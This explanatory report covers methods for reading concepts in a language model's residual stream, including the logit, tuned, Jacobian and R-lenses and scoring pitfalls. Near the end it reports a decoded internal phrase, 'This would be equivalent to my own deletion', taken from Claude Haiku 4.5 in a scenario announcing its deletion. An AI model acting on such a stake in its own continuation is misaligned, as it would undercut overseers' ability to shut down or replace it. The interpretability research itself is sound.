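# Concepts in a Language Model's Residual Stream: Intermediate Reasoning or Convergence to the Output?

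## What does it mean for a concept to be present at a token position?

Large language models compute their output by passing vectors, which are long lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those vectors encode. They often find that a concept, such as a number or a country, is strongly represented at some layer and at a place in the text where the model does not write it. There are at least two possible explanations: the model may be holding an intermediate result that it will use later, or it may be converging on what it is about to output. These are easy to confuse because the measurement that detects the concept can look the same in both cases. Telling them apart starts with understanding what the vectors are and which parts of the model can use information from which others.

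### The residual stream and the timing constraint

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token position has its own vector. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so it accumulates the contributions of all the layers so far. This running vector is the *residual stream*. In DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, it has about 7,000 entries and passes through about 60 layers. A *cell* is one pair of layer and token position, so ten tokens of text in DeepSeek V3 make about 600 cells.

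After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model does this at every position of the prompt, but only the prediction at the last position determines what it outputs.

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that a position can read from itself and from earlier positions but never from later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, put the whole flow of information into one line. With r(t, l) for the residual stream at position t after layer l, and F_l for the computation of layer l:

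r(t, l) = F_l( r(1, l−1), …, r(t, l−1) )

Later positions can therefore read what layer l writes at position t only from layer l+1 on. If a concept first appears at layer 55 of 60, only the last five layers can use it, at that position or any later one. Adding positions gives the model more vectors, but no more layers in sequence. The model can get around this limit by writing a token, which re-enters at the first layer and can then be processed by every layer. Only the written token goes back, so writing "74" returns the number to the first layer, but writing a dot does not.

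The constraint can cause errors. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate entity (Lennon in this example) first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite knowing both facts separately. The delay was small or absent in three of their six models. They then copied vectors from later layers into earlier ones and resumed the computation, so that late content could pass through more layers. For up to 66% of the failures, they found at least one pair of layers that produced the right answer. This is a best case because they searched over layers for each query, but it suggests that many failures occurred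 because content appeared in too late a layer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, reports that accuracy on such queries also improved substantially with an added mechanism that lets lower layers reuse higher-layer information from other positions.

A final answer can become decodable at an earlier layer than an intermediate step. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that on four-step queries in Llama 3, the final entity appears at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity does at the subject of the query. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so an intermediate that first forms at layer 12, for example, cannot have contributed to an answer already present at layer 10. Either the intermediate existed earlier in a form that the decoding missed, or the model reached the answer without it, so decoding an intermediate does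 not by itself show that the model used it.

### Reading a cell with the logit lens

A vector of 7,000 numbers means nothing to a human reader, so researchers translate it into tokens. A method that does this is a *lens*. The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced on GPT-2. It takes the step that the model performs after its last layer and performs it early, on the residual stream h at any cell:

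softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalization. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, interprets the formula as giving the token that the model would produce if no later layer added anything. It is a little surprising that the middle layers yield readable words, since nothing forces them to use the same coordinates as the last layer. *interpreting GPT* attributes this readability partly to the additive design, which tends to keep the coordinates the same unless there is a reason to change them. The logit lens becomes unreliable in early layers, and two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, insert a fitted map for each layer before the unembedding.

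At each cell, a lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, with rank 1 at the top. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and 129,000 in DeepSeek V3. In an example from *J-Space*, a small Gemma model from Google with 34 layers is given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the last position, the lower layers show fillers such as "been" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Unlike "eight", "spider" is not a plausible next word here.

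*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) uses a concept's percentile rank rather than the size of its signal, and gives this measure the deliberately modest name "lens visibility". One reason to use ranks is that, for any positive factor, there is a network that computes exactly the same function with its residual stream at a given layer multiplied by that factor. Raw magnitudes can therefore differ between layers without any difference in what the model does. Normalization removes the factor and leaves the ranks unchanged.

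A concept is "present" at a cell if its token ranks high enough there under a given lens, but researchers set different thresholds. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who introduced the Jacobian lens, require a top-10 rank in one experiment and a top-3 rank in another. Some studies rank only numbers instead of the whole vocabulary. Whether a concept counts as present also depends on how many cells researchers search. Lincroft and colleagues warn that presence in this sense is limited evidence of what the model uses. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list.

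### The local next token and the eventual answer

The 2020 post already favoured convergence to the output as the explanation. In GPT-2, the distributions at successive layers gradually approached the final one, often getting close to it well before the last layer, and the post suggested that the model mostly works by refining guesses about the output. If so, whatever a lens shows at the middle layers is a draft of the next token. This is reasonable for ordinary text, but it leaves open which output the draft is for, since every position has its own next token.

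The running example is a question from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026): "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten has atomic number 74 and carbon has 6, so the answer is 80. The prompt includes an instruction to reply with only the number and no reasoning. Five worked examples in the same format come before the question. The question is followed by *filler tokens*, which have no task content, such as ten dots in a row, and then the label "Answer:".

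The *local next token* is the token that the model predicts at the position where one takes the reading. At "tungsten" it is presumably "plus". At the fifth dot it is a sixth dot, and at the tenth it is whatever leads into the label. The *eventual answer* is 80, and it coincides with the local next token at only one position, the one right before the model replies. There, an 80 that climbs the ranking from layer to layer is just what convergence to the next token would look like. At the fifth dot it is not. A vector converging to that position's own output would converge to a dot, and an 80 there needs some other explanation. (Brauer and colleagues rank only number tokens in these readings, which keeps the dot itself out of the list.)

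A position can also hold both content for the next token and content of another kind. Gurnee and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the position in the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens's top token was "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same position, then "seven" at later layers, then "edly", so the result of the calculation appeared there even though the model was not about to output it.

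Rofin and colleagues identify two ways, besides the direct one, that training on next-token prediction produces such content. In *pre-caching*, the model learns to compute something at one position for use at later ones. It can learn this because attention carries the training signal from errors at later positions back to earlier ones. They built a toy task that requires pre-caching. After a run of random tokens, the model must produce the tokens that most often followed "A". To do so, it has to mark each position that comes after an "A", although the mark doesn't help predict the random token that comes next. Models trained without the backward signal between positions could not learn the task. In *circuit sharing*, a feature that is useful at one position tends to show up at others, including positions where it isn't useful, because all positions use the same weights.

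How much each route matters in real models is less clear. Rofin and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, focusing on squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. Circuit sharing (95% interval 2.93 to 9.91 on their measure of influence) and pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) both contributed to the model's representation of these squares, though pre-caching apparently contributed less. An earlier study of language models, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. Both routes can put content at a position where it is not needed to predict the next token, but only pre-caching puts it there because it is useful at a later position.

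### Five readings of the same result

An *intermediate* is a value or concept, other than the answer, that the model needs to reach the answer, such as 74 in the sum. If a lens shows a concept at a cell, at least five explanations are possible.

The concept may be *scratchpad content*, a representation inside the model that later computation uses. In this report, "scratchpad" always refers to something held in the vectors, though elsewhere it often means the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Alternatively, the reading may show *output convergence*, in which the representation at a position comes to encode what the model is about to output.

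Another case is *planned output*, a word that the model represents before the position where it will output it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its lens readings at the start of the next line, and it ended that line with "fight." A planned word is a future output but may also shape the words before it, so it is not clearly either intermediate reasoning or convergence to the output.

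A concept may also be an *echo of the prompt*, a trace of a word the model has just read. In *interpreting GPT*, the rare word "plasma" stayed unusually high in the ranking at its own position, long after most input words had dropped. Echoes are a problem mainly when the prompt names the concept. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in an experiment whose prompt named two strategies, repeating a choice and switching. Only the strategy that suited the situation ranked high, whereas an echo would have made both rank high.

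Last, the concept may be an *unused association*, which the model computes because the context evokes it but doesn't use for the task at hand. When the same researchers had the model continue a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish after they replaced that concept's representation with the one for "French". The model clearly used the language of the passage, but apparently not through the representation that the lens had found.

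Suppose that, in the running example, the lens shows 74 at one of the dots and the model then answers 80. The 74 can't be convergence to the answer, because the answer is 80. If the model had wrongly answered 74, convergence would remain possible, so one has to know the model's answer. An echo is unlikely, because the question contains the word "tungsten" and not the number. An association is still possible, because "tungsten" may bring up 74 whether or not the model goes on to add it to 6. A reading of 74 is therefore good evidence that the model retrieved tungsten's atomic number, and weaker evidence that it used that number in the sum.

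There is less evidence about whether the model uses the 80. Brauer and colleagues find the sum at the dots just before the answer position, but only in the last layers, so few layers remain to use it. The lens would show 80 there under either of two explanations. The answer position may copy the sum from the dots, which would make it scratchpad content even though it is not an intermediate. Or the answer position may add the two addends itself, while the 80 at the dots is an early version of the same output that no later computation uses.

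## Does the reading method itself lean toward the output?

A lens translates a vector from the middle of the model into tokens. If researchers choose a lens by how well it predicts the output, it will tend to show the output, so apparent convergence may come from the lens rather than the model. There are many lenses, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of them, but most of the debate concerns three. The logit lens unembeds the vector unchanged. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first apply a layer-specific map, and researchers obtain the two lenses' maps in very different ways.

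### Fitting a map to the output

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced the tuned lens as a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer l it has a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l, called the bias:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts A_l and b_l so that the result at each position matches the model's own final distribution there as closely as possible. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens. This helps anyone studying how a prediction develops, but it is a problem for anyone looking for intermediates.

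A map fitted by regression to predict the output learns to use whatever in the vector correlates with the output, whether or not the model has computed the output yet. For the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the intermediate is Mars and the answer is red. Suppose a middle layer encodes "Mars" and "color" but not yet "red". The final distribution gives "red" a high probability and "Mars" a low one, so the map loses accuracy whenever it ranks "Mars" first. It gains accuracy if it learns to score color words highly when the vector indicates a question about color. The map then does some of the later layers' computation, and the reader sees an answer that the model may not have reached.

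Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with Mars as the intermediate, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 (38% of the model's depth) onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On a line of verse, the tuned lens mostly showed whitespace. It did list some intermediates, but ranked them below the predicted outputs. They call this skipping ahead to the output. They suggest that the tuned lens picks up early signals of what kind of token the answer will be and then shows the most likely token of that kind. If they are right, "red" at layer 38 is not evidence that the model had reached that answer by that layer.

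The tuned lens is even less informative in about the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix is close to the identity there, so nearly all of its difference from the logit lens comes from the bias. When they removed the bias, the two lenses gave almost the same readings. The bias is the same for every input, so the tuned lens predicts better in these layers because it adds a constant, not because it extracts more from the vector.

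### Deriving a map from effects on the output

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a map that describes how the model's final vectors would change if the vector at an earlier cell changed slightly. This map is not fitted to the output.

Write r(t, l) for the residual stream at position t after layer l, as before, and L for the last layer. Add a small vector δ to r(t, l) and let the model run on. The final vector at position t' then changes by approximately

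[∂r(t', L) / ∂r(t, l)] δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in entry i of the final vector per unit change in entry j of the earlier vector. Attention is causal, so only positions from t onward can change.

This matrix is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text that resembles pretraining data:

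J_l = average of ∂r(t', L) / ∂r(t, l) over prompts, over t, and over t' ≥ t

That leaves one fixed matrix per layer. To read a cell, one multiplies its vector by the matrix and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The entries of the matrix come from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains that each backward pass starts from one entry of the final vector, at all valid target positions at once, and returns one row of the matrix. This takes a lot of compute, but only has to be done once per model.

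Setting J_l to the identity matrix I gives the logit lens. The residual stream is additive, so the Jacobian for t' = t equals I plus the effects that pass through the later layers. Near the end of the model, few layers remain, so I is a good approximation and the logit lens works fairly well. At earlier layers, the logit lens leaves out more of these effects.

### What averaging removes and later positions add

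A Jacobian from a single prompt would have some of the tuned lens's problem. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" at the last position makes the model more likely to write "8", so a lens based on this prompt alone would translate "spider" partly into "8". Hardly any of a thousand unrelated texts would be about how many legs a spider has, so averaging over them mostly removes that effect. It leaves the effect "spider" has in most contexts, which is to make the model more likely to write "spider". Gurnee and colleagues describe this as separating a general disposition to express a concept from the particular use of that concept in one context. The average does not need many prompts, since their J-lens already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens with 10.

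However, averaging can't remove an effect that is common to most contexts. If "spider" makes "web" more likely in almost every context, "web" will tend to rise in the list whenever "spider" is present.

The average also includes effects on later positions, because a concept may matter only for something the model will write further on, as with the planned rhyme "fight". In a prompt of 128 tokens, there are 8,256 pairs of positions with t' ≥ t, and only 128 of them have t' = t. The present position counts for more than its share of the pairs, since the residual stream carries the vector directly only to that position. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for an open model, reports that the reference code leaves out the last position of each prompt as a source, because no later positions follow it and its Jacobian would add a spurious near-identity term to the average.

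The J-lens probably reveals intermediates mainly because it uses averaged effects instead of a fit, and less because it includes effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues restricted the lens to the present token (t' = t only), which brings it closer to the logit lens. They report that their qualitative results held up under this and several other changes.

### Where the map should end

The formula above ends at the last layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 ends one layer earlier. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings. They suggest that this layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction and has less to do with meaning. A map that includes it would translate every earlier vector partly according to what that layer does for the next token. Stopping before it recovered intermediates slightly better, so the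 choice apparently makes only a small difference in this model.

The choice of target layer also affects how to interpret agreement between lenses. J_l is exactly the identity at the target layer, as *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* points out, so the J-lens and the logit lens must agree there whatever the model is doing. In Olmo 3 7B, which has 32 layers, the target is layer 30, counting from zero. The same page warns that layer-indexing mistakes are hard to notice. Using the vector that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it gave a map with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one, and the readings still looked sensible. An error of one layer is small, but it could matter for a claim that one concept appears just before another.

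### J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_l is a *J-lens vector*, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one vocabulary token. A model like DeepSeek V3 would have 129,000 of these vectors in a space of about 7,000 dimensions. Combinations of them can usually produce any vector, so it would be uninformative to say that a vector is a combination of J-lens vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations. They define the *J-space* at a layer as the set of weighted sums of k J-lens vectors, where k is small and no weight is negative. They usually set k to 25 or less, because they found that about this many J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time. The J-space component of a vector is the point in that set nearest to it. This component typically accounts for a small part of the variance in the model's activations, and at most 10% at any layer.

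Most of what a cell contains is therefore outside the J-space, and the model can represent a concept that the J-lens does not show. A reading also does not show how the model arrived at a concept. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the J-lens as a method for finding variables rather than algorithms, and says it will probably reveal little about how the model computes those variables.

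### Does a lens defined by effects on output favour the output?

The J-lens may seem open to the same complaint as the tuned lens. It scores directions by their effect on what the model writes, so it may find only content that is on its way to being written.

The method does lean partly toward the output, because the J-lens finds concepts that the model could put into words and can miss information that the model uses in other forms. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have had some measure of their length. Yet no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens readings anywhere in the prompt.

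But a model could say many more things than it is about to say, and the evidence suggests that the J-lens covers this larger set. When the same researchers asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions. Those numbers could have reflected the coming answer. When the researchers asked for the first letter of the count instead, the model answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. Averaged over eleven passages, numbers were most common in the readings under the first-letter question. If the J-lens only picked up words the model was going to output, numbers should have been most common when the model had to state the count.

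Other readings show concepts that occur in neither the prompt nor the output. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done". For code that contained a mistake, the readings indicated that the model had detected a bug. A tuned lens would tend to rank such words low because its training rewards only a match with the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses more systematically, on six sets of prompts:

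- factual questions that need two steps
- questions in languages other than English
- arithmetic in which the order of operations matters
- short passages that evoke a concept without naming it
- misspelled words
- the first lines of rhyming couplets

The test compared three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had an intermediate known in advance, a single token that was absent from the prompt and different from the predicted output, and each lens was read at one chosen position. The intermediate counted as recovered if it ranked high enough at any layer, which is a generous rule but the same for all three lenses. The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on the two-step questions and the evocative passages, and substantially on the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the evocative passages and the couplets. In those two sets, the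 next token at the chosen position is just a period or a line break, so a lens that leans toward the next token shows nothing useful.

The order reversed on a test of how well each lens predicts the model's actual next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth and the J-lens did worst, falling below even the logit lens through most of the network. This counts against the complaint, because a lens biased toward the next token should predict it well. The result may also help explain a failed replication on GPT-2, *J-Lens*, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer in the thousands at most layers.

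Between about layers 62 and 92 on the scale of 100, the logit lens's readings grow steadily more like the J-lens's, while the tuned lens's readings differ from both. In the last few layers, all three show the predicted next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens very useful in practice, and the reason for doubting tuned-lens results does not apply to older results that rely on the logit lens in later layers.

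On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Some of this difference may arise because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that affect the output.

These tests cover only intermediates and the next token, so none of them measures whether the J-lens favours the eventual answer at positions well before it. The lens's design gives some reason to suspect that it does. In the running example about tungsten and carbon, suppose the vector at the fifth dot contains something that makes the model more likely to write "80" several tokens later. The J-lens is built to pick this up because it counts effects on later positions. A high rank for 80 at that dot might then reflect only what the model is likely to write later.

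### Reading the early layers

The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers hold little that the model could put into words, or whether they hold such content and the lens fails to read it. An averaged Jacobian that starts at an earlier layer spans more layers, so its errors can build up more.

The post *R-lens* tests the second possibility by changing how backpropagation treats a few operations. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs:

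- *Normalization.* A normalization step divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so making the vector longer changes nothing. The ordinary gradient along the vector's own direction is therefore about zero, even though the result depends entirely on that vector. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant.
- *Multiplication.* Some steps multiply two quantities, a and b. Multiplying each quantity by its ordinary gradient gives ab both times, which counts the product twice. The R-lens assigns half to each.
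- *Activation function.* Many models use the function z·σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. The R-lens uses σ(z) as the slope and ignores the fact that σ(z) also changes with z.

In all three cases, slope times input now equals what the step produced. This suits a lens, which multiplies its map by the whole vector, while an ordinary Jacobian only describes the effect of small changes to that vector.

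*R-lens* compares the R-lens and J-lens by how often the intermediate ranks in the top 10 at a given layer, averaged over layers. The R-lens did better in all but the smallest models of each type tested, and its lead grew with model size, up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). Its readings at early layers also contained far fewer meaningless tokens. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions much more than removing the J-lens direction did. Other researchers can check these comparisons with the matched pairs of both lenses for eight models, which are public as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

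In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" at the token "Jordan" at layer 4, while the J-lens shows it only at layer 20. Attention is causal, so the activations at "Jordan" cannot depend on the later words "plays the sport of". Although "basketball" is also the correct answer, the R-lens is therefore more likely showing an association with the name than early convergence to the output. Later positions may then use that association. The same caution applies to "Japan", which the R-lens shows at the token "sushi" at layer 2 in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated.

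These results suggest that the J-lens misses some content in early layers, at least in larger models. *R-lens* supports this with linear classifiers trained to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes. The layers at which these classifiers became nearly perfect roughly indicate how early a lens could succeed, and the R-lens came closer to them than the J-lens did. The J-lens finds most of the R-lens's early concepts at later layers, so the R-lens is mainly useful for showing when a concept appears. There are exceptions, such as at "Verona", where the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000.

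Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute another part of the noise to the averaging, because some source positions contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. They report, as a preliminary result, that it finds intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The learned weights reintroduce some fitting, so the J++ lens may lean toward the output more than the J-lens does, which is worth checking.

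### False positives and longer words

A token can rank high even if the model doesn't represent that exact concept, because J-lens vectors for related tokens point in similar directions and one strong concept can raise the ranks of others like it. When Sonnet 4.5 counted the characters in a line of 40, the J-lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". In the running example, a 73 or 75 near the top of the list might only be a side effect of 74. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes look for a small set of J-lens vectors that together reconstruct the activation, which usually gives a less repetitive list than ranking every token separately. They also found positions where they couldn't interpret the top tokens, and they have not measured how common these are. Even a clear list doesn't show how its concepts relate. It may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that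 the eight refers to the legs.

The J-lens can also name only single-token concepts. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on 126 questions that need an unspoken intermediate and found that its success fell sharply when the intermediate was longer than one token.

To get around this, they built a *template lens*. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would naturally come. They then averaged the model's vectors at the ends of those passages and computed the direction that best separates these vectors from the ones for other words. The template lens works about equally well for words of any length, but it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. Both methods learn which vectors tend to precede which outputs, and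 finding the skipping in a second such method makes it more likely that this fitting causes it.

They then trained a model to describe vectors from Claude Haiku 4.5 in short phrases, using template directions as building blocks. At most positions, the phrases read like upcoming text. At periods, line breaks and similar places, they often read like comments on the situation. In one transcript, an email announced that an AI system was due for deletion, and one phrase at the email's timestamp was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let Haiku continue from that point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The describing model's training did not distinguish these positions from others, so the difference presumably comes from the vectors.

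## What does a best-position score measure?

A lens gives a ranked list of tokens at every layer and token position, so ten dots after a question yield about 600 lists in a model like DeepSeek V3. Researchers use different rules to reduce these lists to a few percentages, and the same lists can score near 100% under one rule and near zero under another.

### Four scores for the same readings

Suppose a study has N examples and each has a target token, such as 74 in the running example about tungsten and carbon. Write rank_i(t, l) for the rank of example i's target at position t and layer l. The researchers choose a threshold k and count a hit wherever the target ranks k or better:

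hit_i(t, l) = 1 if rank_i(t, l) ≤ k, otherwise 0

They also choose a set C of cells to search. The *per-example best* score takes the most favourable cell separately for each example:

(1/N) Σ_i max over C of hit_i(t, l)

A best-position score is the share of examples in which the concept was readable in at least one cell, and that cell can differ between examples.

The *dataset-best* score averages over the examples first and then takes the most favourable cell:

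max over C of (1/N) Σ_i hit_i(t, l)

The per-example best and the dataset-best are both best-position scores. The dataset-best shows where the concept is usually readable. It only makes sense if positions correspond across examples, which is easy with dots and harder with ordinary text.

A *fixed-position* score involves no maximum. The researchers choose a cell (t*, l*) before they look at the results:

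(1/N) Σ_i hit_i(t*, l*)

A score taken from the last layer at the position just before the answer measures whether the concept is readable when the model is about to answer.

The *summed* score works with strengths instead of ranks. With s_i(v; t, l) for the strength of token v in example i, such as the probability that the lens gives it, the total for a token is

S_i(v) = Σ over C of s_i(v; t, l)

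The target counts as found if it has one of the m highest totals. A high total usually means the concept recurs, but one strong reading can also produce it. A token with 0.9 at a single cell ranks above a token with 0.05 at each of ten cells, but below one with 0.1 at each of ten.

For the same threshold and cells, the fixed-position score cannot exceed the dataset-best, and the dataset-best cannot exceed the per-example best. The gaps can be large. If there are 100 examples and 100 cells, and the target is readable at exactly one cell in each example, and that cell is different for every example, then the per-example best is 100% while each cell scores 1%.

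### A perfect score and a wrong answer

Here is an invented grid for the running example. Each entry gives the ranks of 74, 6 and 80, in that order, among number tokens only. The model outputs 81, so 81 ranks first at the answer position after layer 60, the last layer.

| Layer | Dot 2 | Dot 6 | Dot 10 | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9, 30, 41 | 14, 12, 22 | 20, 15, 6 | 31, 26, 2 |
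| 50 | 1, 22, 38 | 5, 1, 19 | 11, 4, 7 | 12, 9, 3 |
| 40 | 2, 35, 44 | 4, 3, 30 | 8, 5, 21 | 9, 6, 11 |
| 30 | 18, 47, 52 | 25, 28, 49 | 33, 31, 40 | 29, 35, 37 |

With k = 1, the per-example best for 74 is perfect because 74 ranks first at the second dot in layer 50. The score for 6 is also perfect because of a different cell. The model's accuracy on the question is still zero. The score only measures whether the lens found each number somewhere, and a model can retrieve both numbers and still add them wrongly. Brauer and colleagues find this pattern in DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, with the addends readable but the sum missing.

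The number 74 ranks 31st at the answer position in layer 60, so a fixed-position score there would be zero. The model may still have retrieved the number and finished using it by that point.

The ranks of 80, the correct sum, show how much can depend on the threshold. Its best rank is 2, reached when the model outputs 81, so it counts as found with k = 2 but not with k = 1. With k = 2, a researcher could report that the correct sum was readable even though the model got the sum wrong. The high rank may only reflect the similarity between 80 and 81.

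Something like this happens in a real model. *The Jacobian lens*, a web page with a small reproduction of the J-lens on the open model Qwen3.5-0.8B, includes the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). The English word "season" enters the top 10 at layer 16 of 24 and reaches rank 2. "Autumn" enters at layer 20 and reaches rank 9. A top-10 rule would count both words as found, but the model gives "année" (year) a probability of 67% and "automne", the correct answer, only 2%.

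Conversely, the score is zero and the accuracy is perfect if the model answers 80 but 74 never ranks high at any cell.

### Chance hits in a large search

Suppose the readings are pure noise, and the target has a 1% chance of ranking first at any given cell. That is the chance of picking the right number at random from 1 to 100. Ten dots and 30 layers make 300 cells. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

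1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.95

The per-example best would therefore be about 95% even though the readings contain no information. Collecting more examples wouldn't lower this score, because each new example is also searched across 300 cells. A fixed-position score on the same noise would be 1%. To limit the chance of a false hit to 5% per example, the researchers would need a rule that noise satisfies at only about one cell in 5,800.

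Ranking the target against the whole vocabulary makes false hits much rarer. A token drawn at random from DeepSeek V3's 129,000 has a 2.3% chance of reaching the top 10 at least once in 300 independent cells. The chance can be much higher for a target that is a common word or related to the prompt, because such words rank high far more often than the average token.

The search also raises the dataset-best score, but by less as the number of examples grows. If chance produces a hit in 10% of examples at every cell, the best of 300 independent cells will typically have a hit rate of 30 to 35% with 20 examples (six or seven hits), and about 14% with 500.

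Real cells are not independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same content. Neighbouring positions often agree too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens's readings with a version in which they shuffled the positions, and found that in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the top token tends to persist across nearby positions.

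This correlation lowers the chance of a false hit. If the 300 cells fall into 30 groups of ten whose cells always agree, there are only 30 independent chances and the probability drops to 26%. If all 300 cells always agree, it is 1%. The expected number of hits is three in every case, but correlated hits occur together, so fewer examples have any. For the same reason, ten hits at neighbouring cells may be little stronger evidence than one. The true figure for a given study lies between these extremes and depends on how correlated the cells are, as well as how many there are.

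### Baselines, distractors and held-out cells

Researchers can measure the rate of false hits by shuffling the labels, so that they search each example's readings for another example's target. For instance, they search the readings from the tungsten question for 26, the atomic number of iron, because another question asks about iron. The shuffled search covers the same cells with the same correlations, so researchers don't have to estimate how many cells are effectively independent. It also corrects for numbers that rank high in every prompt. Brauer and colleagues report a shuffled baseline of about 1% for their decoding method, far below their actual scores.

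A baseline of this kind can change what a result means. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to keep two concepts in mind while it copied a sentence. At tokens where one concept was in the J-lens's top 10, the other was there too 46% of the time. That is no more than one would expect by chance, because the rate was 53% when they took the second concept's readings from a different prompt. For a concept and the result of a calculation, the rate was 9% against a baseline of 29%, so those two do seem to share a token less often than chance would predict.

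A search over the whole response would largely miss that separation. When the researchers counted a task's content as present if it reached the top five anywhere in the response, the calculated result was present in 95% of trials with one task and 72% with two, and the other declines were smaller. The per-example best shows that both kinds of content occurred, but not whether they occurred at different places.

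Another problem with shuffled labels is that a number from an unrelated question is easy to rule out. A better test compares 74 with *distractors*, wrong candidates that resemble the target, such as 73 and 75. When the top numbers in Brauer and colleagues' method are wrong, they are usually other quantities from the same problem or differ from the target by one. The shuffled baseline can therefore be low even if nearby wrong numbers appear often. If 75 appears as often as 74, the lens gives only the approximate value.

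An experiment with lists shows why distractors matter. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 words and counted a word as present at a comma if it reached the top 25 at any layer from 38 to 92, on their scale of 100. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the entire list counted as present after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet. These unread words serve as distractors, and the fact that they counted as present suggests that the model was representing the category rather than remembering the individual items.

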